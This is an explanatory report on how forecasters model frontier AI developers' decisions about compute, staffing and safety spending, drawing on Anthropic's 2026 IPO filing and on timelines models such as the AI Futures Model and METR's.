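# Modelling AI developers' compute, staffing and safety investment decisions

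## The three decisions and the ways a model can treat them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three of their decisions largely determine how fast AI advances and at what risk: how much compute they buy and what they use it for, how many people they hire, and how much they give up for safety. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train, test and run AI models, or the calculations the chips perform. Forecasters and economists model these decisions in very different ways. Some specify spending for each year, and some use a formula. Others work out what a company with a given aim would do, or what several competing companies would do.

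### What a developer decides

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend 50 billion dollars on compute in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the research institute Epoch AI.

After buying compute, a developer must divide it among uses that compete for the same chips. Gan (2026) distinguishes three such uses in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods, safety research makes models less likely to cause harm, and customer compute runs finished models for paying customers. Much of capability research consists of experiments that test ideas before a developer uses them in a final training run, and many forecasts treat this experiment compute as a separate quantity. Gan assumes a starting split, in round figures, of 50 percent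 for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers.

The size of a budget and how it is divided are separate decisions that are easily confused. If a developer's compute doubles every six months, a constant 5 percent share for safety gives the safety team twice as many chips after six months. If the developer cut that share to 2.5 percent over the same period, the team would have as many chips as before. With a smaller cut, safety would get more compute but a smaller share of the total. The two decisions are also made on different timescales. In a filing that Gan cites, Anthropic reports that it contracts for most of its compute years ahead, but it describes the compute it has as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, customers or internal use.

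A developer likewise decides how many people to hire and for what work. The most important factors for a forecast are the number of researchers and engineers and whether more chips could make up for fewer of them. Economists call the ease of replacing one input with another the elasticity of substitution. Models of AI progress often treat staffing in less detail than compute. In the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson built to study how quickly AI might automate the economy, labour follows a path set outside the model, according to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves researchers out of its research equation because compute may be the tighter limit.

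Safety work requires compute and staff, and it can also take time. A developer may hold back a finished model for further tests, or slow the whole programme by moving compute out of capability research. The delay from moving compute depends on whether total compute is growing. Gan models a takeoff period that lasts 18 months at full speed, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute used for it. If the developer halves capability research's share of compute, the period ends 4.1 months late when total compute doubles every six months, and 7.5 months late when it doesn't grow. To estimate the delay, a modeller therefore needs to know total compute over time as well as how it is divided.

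### Why a forecast needs these quantities

Forecasts of AI progress mostly start from compute, because simple formulas based on it have predicted the performance of AI models rather well. Raw compute doesn't account for improvements in algorithms, so researchers use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the calculations, the same chips provide twice the effective compute. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the world economy, draws on estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. If the halving time is twelve months, a developer that triples its chips in a year ends the year with six times the effective compute.

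Representing algorithmic progress as a single multiplier can hide differences between small and large training runs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report one set of estimates in which efficiency in the main phase of training grew by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier. If those estimates are right, the multiplier depends on how much compute a developer already has, which makes it harder to model chips and algorithms separately.

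Better algorithms come from research, and research costs money. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experiment compute. The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves. The positive number λ measures how much extra experiment compute speeds up discovery, and the positive number β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as old ones accumulate. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency can keep growing at a constant percentage rate only if experiment compute grows at β/λ times that rate. If the growth rate of experiment compute halves permanently, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency eventually halves too. A general slowdown in chip purchases therefore lowers a forecast of effective compute both by leaving fewer chips for training and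 by slowing discovery.

AI models now do part of this research. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop. They ask when the loop would be strong enough for progress to accelerate with human researchers and compute held constant. This would require a one percent gain in algorithmic efficiency to raise the speed of further improvement by more than one percent, counting every route by which past progress affects new progress. In their calibration, that condition holds if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score for AI models, makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, and they see signs that it is rising. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, so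 it is quite uncertain. But as long as the loop stays below the threshold, the growth rate falls unless developers keep adding chips and people, so a forecaster still has to predict what developers will do.

There is also a longer loop, in which better models bring in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute makes better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is clearly already operating within individual firms. It depends on the developer deciding to reinvest revenue in compute, so the modeller has to represent that decision.

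### Inputs from outside, choices from inside

An exogenous input is a quantity the modeller sets, and it does not change when the rest of the model changes. An endogenous choice is a quantity the model determines, so it responds when conditions change.

Whether a quantity is exogenous depends on the model. In a model of the apple market, the weather is exogenous, and Ouliaris's *Economic Models*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, classifies it the same way. A late frost cuts the harvest, but the price of apples has no effect on the frost. The price is endogenous because it rises after the frost until buyers want no more apples than growers have to sell. A bakery working out the cost of its pies would treat the price of apples as exogenous, since nothing the bakery does will change it much.

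The same goes for a developer's spending. A reader can find out how a model treats it by changing something else in the model, such as the price of chips, and seeing whether the spending changes.

### Four treatments

Suppose, then, that the price of AI chips halves.

In the simplest treatment, the modeller fixes the whole path of a decision in advance, such as the dollars spent on compute in each year to 2030, and the model calculates the consequences for AI progress. Epoch AI did this when it projected the training compute of future models, using conservative, median and aggressive scenarios for investment in the largest training run. If the price of chips halves, a developer on a path set in dollars buys twice as many, while one on a path set in chips spends half as much. The developer doesn't reconsider the path in either case. A fixed path is easy to inspect, and a reader who dislikes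 it can substitute another. But it can include combinations no company would choose, such as spending that keeps doubling after revenue has collapsed.

A spending rule is a formula that ties spending to the state of the model without deriving it from an objective. The modeller supplies the formula, its coefficients and a starting point. For example, a rule might have a developer spend 60 percent of last year's revenue on compute, so its spending rises and falls with revenue. The Full Takeoff Model uses a spending rule in which investment grows faster once people "wake up" to AI's economic potential. The revenue loop in Cunningham and colleagues' model is also a spending rule, in which one percent more output brings one percent faster accumulation of compute. If chip prices halve under the 60 percent rule, the developer spends the same amount this year and gets twice as many chips. Its models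 then improve, revenue rises and next year's spending rises too. The share spent on compute stays at 60 percent, even if cheaper chips are a good reason to change it.

With an optimiser, the percentage is calculated by the model. The modeller states an objective, the available options, the limits on them and what the decision-maker believes about the future, then solves for the spending that best serves the objective. The decision-maker may be a developer seeking profit, a social planner (an imagined single decision-maker who chooses all spending to maximise a society's welfare), as in GATE, or a regulator who minimises the chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's model. When chips get cheaper, each one costs less but more are worth buying, so total spending may rise or fall depending on how quickly the value of an additional chip declines.

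Ouliaris describes a disagreement among economists that bears on the choice between a rule and an optimiser. Some insist on deriving every equation from people who maximise something, because they think only such a model can show how behaviour would change under a new policy. Others prefer equations that reflect experience with the data. They accept that these equations are a poor guide to a policy's effects, but argue that they give better predictions, especially in the near term. A further difficulty with the optimiser is that its solution is what a decision-maker with the stated aim ought to do. It forecasts what AI developers will do only if they share that aim and can see about as far ahead as the modelled decision-maker.

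An optimiser also decides alone, whereas developers watch each other. The most ambitious treatment therefore solves for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two developers would both prefer that neither releases a model before completing its safety tests, but each does better by releasing early whatever the other does. Both then release early, though both would have preferred to wait. A single planner in charge of both companies would have waited. The modeller has to specify the rivals, what each of them wants and knows, the order in which they move, and how the result depends on all their choices together. The model then gives each rival's spending on speed and on safety, and the resulting risk. In such a model, cheaper chips can raise or lower safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* finds that among identical rivals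 they raise it only if scaling up all spending improves safety faster than performance. Some games have several equilibria, and then the modeller needs a reason for picking one.

Each step from the fixed path to the equilibrium explains more of what developers do but requires facts that are harder to observe, so the order is not a ranking by accuracy. Anyone can check a fixed spending path against a company's accounts a year later, whereas an equilibrium model can depend on how much a chief executive fears coming second, which companies do not publish.

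### Mixed treatments, and what stays outside

Few models use a single treatment throughout, so readers have to check whether each quantity is endogenous rather than ask it of the model as a whole. In Gan's model, total compute follows a fixed path and doubles every six months, while a regulator optimises its division among capability research, safety research and customers. Gan fixes the total because developers buy compute well before they use it. This is reasonable over the two and a half years that Gan compares, but it would be much harder to defend over ten years, since a developer with idle chips would buy fewer. The model represents competition as a fixed limit on delay. No milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake, but the rival never reacts to anything the developer does.

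Even endogenous choices depend on exogenous numbers. How hard developers race depends on the prize for winning and on what each firm has to spend, both of which the modeller sets. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence and derives their split between speed and safety from the equilibrium. In that model, more resources per firm always bring the expected arrival forward, but they can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. A reader who doubts the model's assumptions about resources has good reason to doubt the split too.

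Where such numbers have not been measured directly, modellers use calibration, which means setting a model's parameters so that it reproduces chosen facts or judgments. Gan needs to know how much a month of safety research reduces later danger, which nobody has measured. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had given a worked example in which the probability of losing control of AI was 75 percent at full speed and 40 percent under a stricter safety regime. Gan treats the stricter regime as a 12-month pause and chooses the productivity of safety research that makes the model produce both figures. At the 5 percent share, each month of safety work then cuts all later danger by roughly 8 percent. The model's conclusions about how to divide compute therefore depend on the group's two judgments and on Gan's interpretation of them.

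Calibration can also use spending to infer beliefs. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the 380 billion dollars that the five largest American technology firms put into capital expenditure in 2025, and from forecasts that this sum would roughly double in 2026. They then set the size of a possible productivity boom so that their model reproduces the rise in investment projected through 2027. Their model thus treats spending as evidence of what investors expect, whereas most forecasts of AI progress have to assume or explain it. Because Wachter and Wachter chose the size of the boom to match those investment figures, the model's fit to them is not evidence that the model is right.

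## What developers are known to spend, and on what

Frontier developers publish little about their spending. Google builds its models inside a much larger business, and OpenAI has put off its stock market listing until 2027, so most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a registration statement, which a company must publish before it sells shares to the public in the United States. It amended the statement on 2 November to add its results for July to September.

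### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent a year earlier. The table shows the breakdown from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Tom's Hardware estimated the figures in the last two rows.

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
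|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Compute makes up more than half of what Anthropic spends. In 2025 it cost $7.33 billion out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it cost $18.8 billion out of $34.5 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Subtracting the first half leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter, 4.8 times as much as in the same quarter of 2025. That growth is slightly faster than the doubling every six months that Gan assumes for compute. However, dollars are an imperfect measure of compute, because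 the price of a chip-hour varies over time and between contracts.

If Anthropic spends only as much on compute in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, its total for the year will be about 29 billion dollars, nearly four times its 2025 total but well short of OpenAI's 50 billion.

The ratio of compute spending to revenue has been much less steady. Anthropic's compute cost twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 percent of its revenue a year later. A rule that sets compute spending at a constant share of revenue would have predicted this poorly. Anthropic links the change to buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Its capacity "did not fluctuate with in-period demand", so when demand surged, the company earned far more from each dollar of compute.

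On that schedule, Anthropic ordered much of the compute it used in early 2026 between the middle of 2024 and the middle of 2025, when its revenue was a small fraction of what it later became. A model that ties spending to revenue therefore needs a delay of a year or more. It also has to use the revenue the developer expected when it placed the order, and that figure doesn't appear in any accounts.

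### How Anthropic divides its compute

Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, down from 44 percent a year earlier. Gan infers that at least 73 percent of the spending went to other uses. Not all of that was research, because it includes free use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which Tom's Hardware estimates at up to 7 percent of all compute.

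Excluding free users leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and internal use. This figure doesn't separate final training runs from the experiments that precede them, or capability research from safety research, so a modeller who needs a figure for experiment compute still has to assume one. Internal use is also hard to classify, because the compute supports research when Claude writes code for a new training method but not when it writes code for the billing system. This distinction matters more as AI does more of the work. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

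Even counting free users, customers received at most 34 percent of Anthropic's compute, well below the 45 percent in Gan's starting split. If other developers divide their compute the same way, they could move more compute to safety from research, and less from customers, than that split implies.

Anthropic's spending on compute for customers more than doubled over the year, but their share of the total fell from 44 to 27 percent because spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold. Spending on customers grew more slowly partly because Anthropic can now answer the same request with less compute, and partly because compute was short. Anthropic reports that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, so it would probably have spent more on serving customers if it had had more chips.

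The shortage is useful evidence for modelling Anthropic as an optimiser, because a developer with customers waiting loses sales on every chip it gives to research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned nearly 7 dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers, before fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude. An extra dollar of serving would probably earn less than this average, but Anthropic still seems to have given up a good deal of immediate revenue for research. The accounts are consistent with it doing so because it expects large profits from better models, or because it wants to stay at the frontier for reasons other than profit.

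### Staff

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up about 170 percent in a year, which implies that it had roughly 2,000 a year earlier. Compute spending grew faster, so compute spending per employee in the third quarter was almost 80 percent higher than a year before. Part of that increase reflects higher prices, because Anthropic bought a lot of expensive short-term compute during the quarter.

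The headcount covers the whole company, including sales staff and lawyers. Forecasting research progress requires the number of researchers and engineers, and how many of them work on safety. A modeller can't infer these from total headcount without assuming that research staff and other staff grow at the same rate, which seems unlikely when revenue has risen more than tenfold.

Pay is also hard to isolate, but the accounts allow a rough upper limit. Anthropic's revenue plus its operating loss gives total operating expenses of about 17 billion dollars for the first half of 2026. Subtracting compute leaves 8 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that fees to partners, mostly cloud companies, rose by 2.7 billion from a year earlier, so they were at least that much. That leaves at most 5.3 billion for salaries, shares given to employees and all other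 expenses. Staff therefore cost Anthropic no more than about 60 percent of what compute cost, and possibly much less.

Headcount may also be a less reliable measure of how much work gets done than it used to be. Anthropic's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Code volume is a poor measure of research output, but the compute that runs Claude is now doing work that engineers used to do. A model with separate inputs for labour and compute has to count that work as one or the other, and the choice affects how much a hiring freeze slows progress in the model.

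### Capacity bought years ahead

Anthropic's amended filing shows about 895.4 billion dollars in signed purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Mint gives a slightly later total of 900.9 billion. Reuters had reported 518 billion in September from a confidential draft, and MarketWatch estimated up to 807 billion in October. These totals can't be used as a time series. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) explains that they use different reporting bases and that the MarketWatch figure combines firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

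About 213.8 billion of the 895.4 billion falls under agreements that include termination rights or take effect only if certain conditions are met, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), an investor's commentary. The remaining amount, roughly three quarters, has neither. The biggest contracts differ a good deal in this respect, according to the terms Tom's Hardware collected from the October filing.

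| Supplier | Stated amount | Period | Anthropic's ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About 161.2 billion dollars | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to 120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in early 2027 |
| Google | At least 114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and doesn't remedy it |
| Amazon | At least 110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't remedy it |
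| Microsoft | At least 44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Microsoft's breach, or capacity that it fails to deliver |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips. A developer in that position can't save much money by slowing down.

Anthropic expects to pay 69.8 billion dollars of the contracts' total in the twelve months after September 2026 and about 447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to CNN Chile. If the later sum includes the earlier one, payments average about 116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of about 39 billion a year. The comparison is approximate because payments and accounting expenses don't fall in exactly the same months, but Anthropic has clearly committed to several times its present rate of spending.

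A modeller could treat this timetable as a fixed path for the next few years, and it would be better grounded than most assumed paths. It would still be an incomplete forecast, because Anthropic can sign more contracts, some existing ones may lapse, and suppliers may deliver late for lack of power connections or chips.

Anthropic can also buy more compute on short notice. In the third quarter it spent 5 billion dollars on short-term commitments, about half of its compute bill. Anthropic says in the filing that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, so the short-term purchases supplied less than half of the chips. These purchases and a 2 billion dollar charge for matching employees' donations were the main reasons that an operating profit of 974 million dollars in the second quarter became a loss of 567 million in the third.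 Anthropic plans to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centres open, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

Spending can fall quickly too. At full delivery, the SpaceXAI contract would cost about 3.1 billion dollars a month, or 9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's total compute cost in the third quarter of 2026. Once the initial periods end, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, and the supplier's parent company also owns xAI, a competing developer. A rival could therefore remove a large part of Anthropic's compute within months, a risk left out of models that treat a developer's total compute as its own decision.

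A model can reasonably hold total compute fixed over a few months, when most of it is committed and the developer mainly decides how to divide it. A more accurate model would include a committed base of compute plus a short-term market in which each additional chip costs more. Chips that the developer orders today start to arrive after 12 to 18 months, so over longer periods it also chooses its total compute. Gan's fixed path over two and a half years therefore fits the first year better than the last.

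Buying so far ahead is risky because the developer has to guess its future revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2026 that a developer could go bankrupt if it planned for its revenue to grow tenfold in a year and it grew only fivefold. Anthropic had 131.7 billion dollars in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, which gives it some room for error. But it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was 17 billion dollars.

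A shortfall in demand would also change how Anthropic divides its compute. If customers bought less than it expected, Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips, but it would lose few sales by using them for research, including safety research. A company short of money might instead use the spare chips to build its next product.

### The spending of the companies that own the chips

Forecasters often use the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to measure investment in AI, since these companies buy many of the chips and build the data centres. Wachter and Wachter calibrated their model to figures of this kind. These figures give some indication of how much compute will exist, but they are a poor estimate of how much frontier developers use, because the companies also buy chips for their own products and for thousands of other customers. Epoch AI concludes that frontier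 developers don't use most AI compute.

Capital spending and a developer's compute bill also overlap. When Google buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, the purchase is part of Google's capital spending, and the rent is part of Anthropic's operating expenses. Adding the two together would count the same chips twice. The timing also differs, because Google pays for the chips up front and Anthropic pays rent for years.

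Some chips are missing from the cloud companies' figures. In several recent deals, a company set up for the purpose has borrowed money, bought chips and rented them to Anthropic, with the chipmaker Broadcom backing the debt. The first of these deals raised 35 billion dollars, and Broadcom announced another worth 63 billion on the day Anthropic filed, according to Hindustan Times. As more chips are financed this way, the capital spending of four or five large companies becomes a less complete measure of the total.

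### Safety

Safety spending is much harder to find than compute spending. Anthropic's three main categories of cost are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. None of them separates out safety, so an investor can't work out how much Anthropic spends on it, although they can work out how much it pays its resellers.

Anthropic reports that, in one sample week it measured in July 2026, safety research took 6 percent of its research compute and 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research, in which AI models do much of the work. If "research compute" roughly matches the 66 percent that Tom's Hardware attributes to training, research and internal use, safety research took about 4 percent of all compute, close to the 5 percent starting value in Gan's model. At the third quarter's rate of spending, a 4 percent share would come to about 400 million dollars a quarter.

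This estimate has a wide margin of error. A single week can easily be unusual, for example because a large training run has just started or a model is about to be released. The result also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety research, which outsiders would find hard to check. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can also advance capability. For example, a method that stops a model from ignoring instructions makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

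A modeller also has to check which total a percentage refers to. Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for developers to give at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 percent is probably far short of that, but it is a share of compute, and a budget also includes salaries. If safety research relies more on people than on chips, its share of the budget would be larger than its share of compute.

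In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to keeping superintelligent AI under control. The words "to date" tied the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in 2023, so later growth would not increase the amount promised. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year and safety researchers received a fifth of the 2023 level each year, their share of the total would fall from 20 percent to 0.7 percent after three years, and OpenAI would still have honoured the pledge. In that scenario, a model that treats the pledge as a constant 20 percent share would give safety 27 times as much compute after three years as the pledge required.

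Developers make some safety decisions in response to events, so these decisions never appear as a share of compute. Developers paused training in 2026 after safety incidents, and incidents also led Anthropic to move about 150 engineers, just under 3 percent of its staff, off product work. A model that holds the safety share constant or plans the whole path at the start cannot represent such decisions. To do so, it would need random incidents and a developer that changes its allocation when one occurs.

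A developer may also act because its models reach a certain level of capability, before anything goes wrong. Anthropic warns in its amended filing that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety framework. Rijo explains that the threshold concerns AI that dramatically accelerates progress, and that crossing it would bring additional safety requirements. A modeller can represent this fairly easily as a spending rule in which the safety share rises once capability passes a given point. It is harder to know whether the company would keep to the rule if doing so became expensive. In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic plays down in the filing how much it would pay for safety, and notes that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. If he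 is right, a model of Anthropic's safety decisions has to include its rivals.

According to its accounts, Anthropic spent about 760 million dollars a week on compute in the third quarter. If it divided that spending as it did in the first half of the year, about 500 million went to training, research and internal use. Pausing all of that work for a week would save almost nothing, since Anthropic must pay for most of the capacity anyway. It could earn extra revenue by using some of the chips to serve waiting customers, although Gan points to a warning in the filing that infrastructure may be poorly suited to the company's actual needs. The main drawback of a short pause is therefore the delay to the next model, and how much that matters to a developer depends largely on how close its competitors are.

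## Choices fixed in advance by the scenario's author

Authors who fix a developer's compute and staffing in advance usually extrapolate from past growth, then judge when and how much it will slow. For safety investment, they more often write a story that branches where the company has to choose.

### Extending a trend and bending it

The judgment about how much growth in training compute will slow can matter more than the current trend. Compute for the largest training systems has been growing by a factor of about 3.5 a year, which would increase it more than 500-fold over another five years. One estimate for 2028 to 2045 is a factor of 1.55 a year, which would increase it ninefold over five years.

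An author can derive the lower figure from chip supply or from investment. If chip production grows by a factor of 1.3 a year and chips become 1.2 times as efficient, available compute grows by a factor of 1.56. If investment grows by a factor of only 1.1 and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute, compute grows by a factor of 1.54. The results are similar, but each calculation includes a guess about how fast companies will build factories or raise their budgets.

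Epoch AI has published arguments for both steady and slowing growth in compute. *AI 2030* argues that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can keep growing at existing rates until 2030, and that a change in investor sentiment is among the more credible reasons they might not. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will probably fund one increase in scale at a time and see what it earns before deciding on the next, because the next increases cost hundreds of billions of dollars and the returns are uncertain. Each tenfold increase also lengthens the time between starting a project and deploying a product, so the increases come further apart.

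Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report is an early example of a spending path whose growth slows at a preset level. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a model comparable to the human brain, then asked when a company would be able and willing to pay for it. In her main forecast, the most expensive training run costs about $1 billion in 2025. Spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1 percent of American GDP, then grows only as fast as the economy. Combined with her projections of cheaper chips and better algorithms, this path gave a median date of 2050 for AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

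Cotra's path looks slow for the period just after 2025. Doubling every two years means growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, whereas Anthropic's compute bill is on course to nearly quadruple in 2026, though the comparison is loose because that bill covers much more than one training run. Tom Davidson extended her framework in a report for Open Philanthropy, and his Full Takeoff Model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Changing a model's inputs can therefore move its forecast by about a decade, even if its structure stays the same.

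### The inputs of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which the group released in December 2025, forecasts when AI will fully automate coding at the leading developer and how quickly superintelligence will follow. The group supplies the developer's compute and human workforce size over time as inputs, and divides the compute by fixed percentages among training, experiments and running AI coders. The group sees a significant chance that growth will soon slow as developers reach limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy.

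The inputs affect progress in several steps. Human coders, AI coders and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run. The model multiplies this quantity by research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, to get research effort, R. Algorithmic efficiency, A, then follows nearly the same equation as in the compute-slowdown paper:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R

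Training compute multiplied by A gives effective compute. As effective compute rises, AI can do more of the coding and its research taste improves, which raises R again. Human staff matter most at the start, because AI gradually takes over their work. Experiment compute still limits progress even when coding takes very few resources. In most of the group's simulations, better software accounts for most of the progress towards human-level AI, so the compute path has much of its effect through experiments.

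The group's comparison with its earlier model gives some idea of how much the inputs matter. With median parameters, a superhuman coder (an AI that codes as well as the company's best engineers, much faster and in many copies) arrives in January 2027 in the older model and December 2031 in the new one. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for about one of the five years, and counting experiment compute as an input accounts for about another. The group attributes two years to a smaller effect of early AI on research and the remaining year to other parameters. It doesn't separate the effect of slower compute growth from that of slower hiring.

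A user noticed that superintelligence took 2.7 years to follow automated coding under one setting and more than 4 years under another, although the setting was supposed to affect only the period before coding was automated. One of the model's authors suspected that the compute path caused the difference. In a later test, the author delayed automated coding to around the start of 2040 in two different ways, and both times superintelligence followed four years and two months after it. This fits that explanation, because compute is growing more slowly when a later takeoff begins. The author thought that growth in human staff mattered less, and that the speed of coding automation might also explain part of the result.

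Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, isn't sure that late takeoffs would be slower. He partly expects them to be faster, because a developer that reaches automated coding in 2040 would have accumulated a vast stock of chips. The disagreement is about whether the amount of compute or its growth rate matters more at that point, and a model in which that rate declines tends to predict slow late takeoffs.

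The group's wider sensitivity analysis mostly varies how strongly progress responds to the inputs, while leaving the input series unchanged. The date of automated coding depends most on assumptions about the length of the tasks AI can complete. The length of the period after that depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves, but several parameters, including the penalty for having a tenth as much experiment compute, can extend it beyond six and a half years.

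METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) keeps the input series and removes most of the rest. METR is an organisation that measures what AI models can do. Its equation is:

dA/dt = (L / (1−f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do, which rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute help. Humans work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When AI can do half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and at 99 percent it gets a hundred times as much. Halving the staff halves the labour per remaining task at every stage, so the hiring path always matters in METR's model. In the AI Futures Model, it eventually stops mattering because AI makes human researchers obsolete.

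The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. The original model used only task length to estimate how much effective compute automated coding requires. The August version also uses developers' revenue and how much AI speeds up their work. The AI Futures Project explains that revenue therefore helps to estimate the compute requirement, while compute and staff still follow trends.

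A reader also questioned the fixed percentages, asking why the model didn't give each use of compute its best share. One author replied that "best" was hard to define. A company that wanted the strongest model by the end of the year would spend all its compute on experiments at first, then switch everything to training so that the final run could use every discovery, but real companies don't work to a single deadline. The author also proposed a check on the percentages. If the division were efficient, moving a chip from running AI coders to running experiments would leave the speed of research unchanged. The author expected the model to fail this check.

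Fixed percentages also hide how a developer chooses to divide its compute between serving customers and doing research and training, a choice that has turned out to matter. A contributor to the discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* doubted that Anthropic could earn much more than OpenAI with less compute. The contributor argued that Anthropic would have to "eat their seed corn", moving compute from research and training to customers, or get much higher margins. Anthropic's accounts show higher margins and a smaller share of compute for paying customers.

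### A slowdown in compute and the length of tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and the compute that developers used for research and training also grew at a steady rate. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker work out how slower compute growth would affect the time horizon.

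They assume that the time horizon depends on effective training compute. Its growth rate is then

growth of horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by one percent. In their main model, experiment compute alone drives algorithmic efficiency, which eventually grows λ/β times as fast. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, the equation becomes

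growth of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research and training compute

Both growth rates were steady from 2019 to 2025, which in this model means ε was constant too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of the time horizon.

The assumption about experiment compute rules out AI systems that do research speeding up progress without additional chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker acknowledge this and intend the forecast to hold only until such a feedback loop begins. If a shortage of researchers slows progress and AI is already relieving it, the model overestimates the delay from a compute slowdown.

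One test of whether ε is constant compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Training methods hardly vary within each family, so differences in the time horizon should come mainly from compute. With a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope explains about 91 percent of the variation. Adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training compute raises this to 95 percent. However, the evidence covers only two families, and many of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

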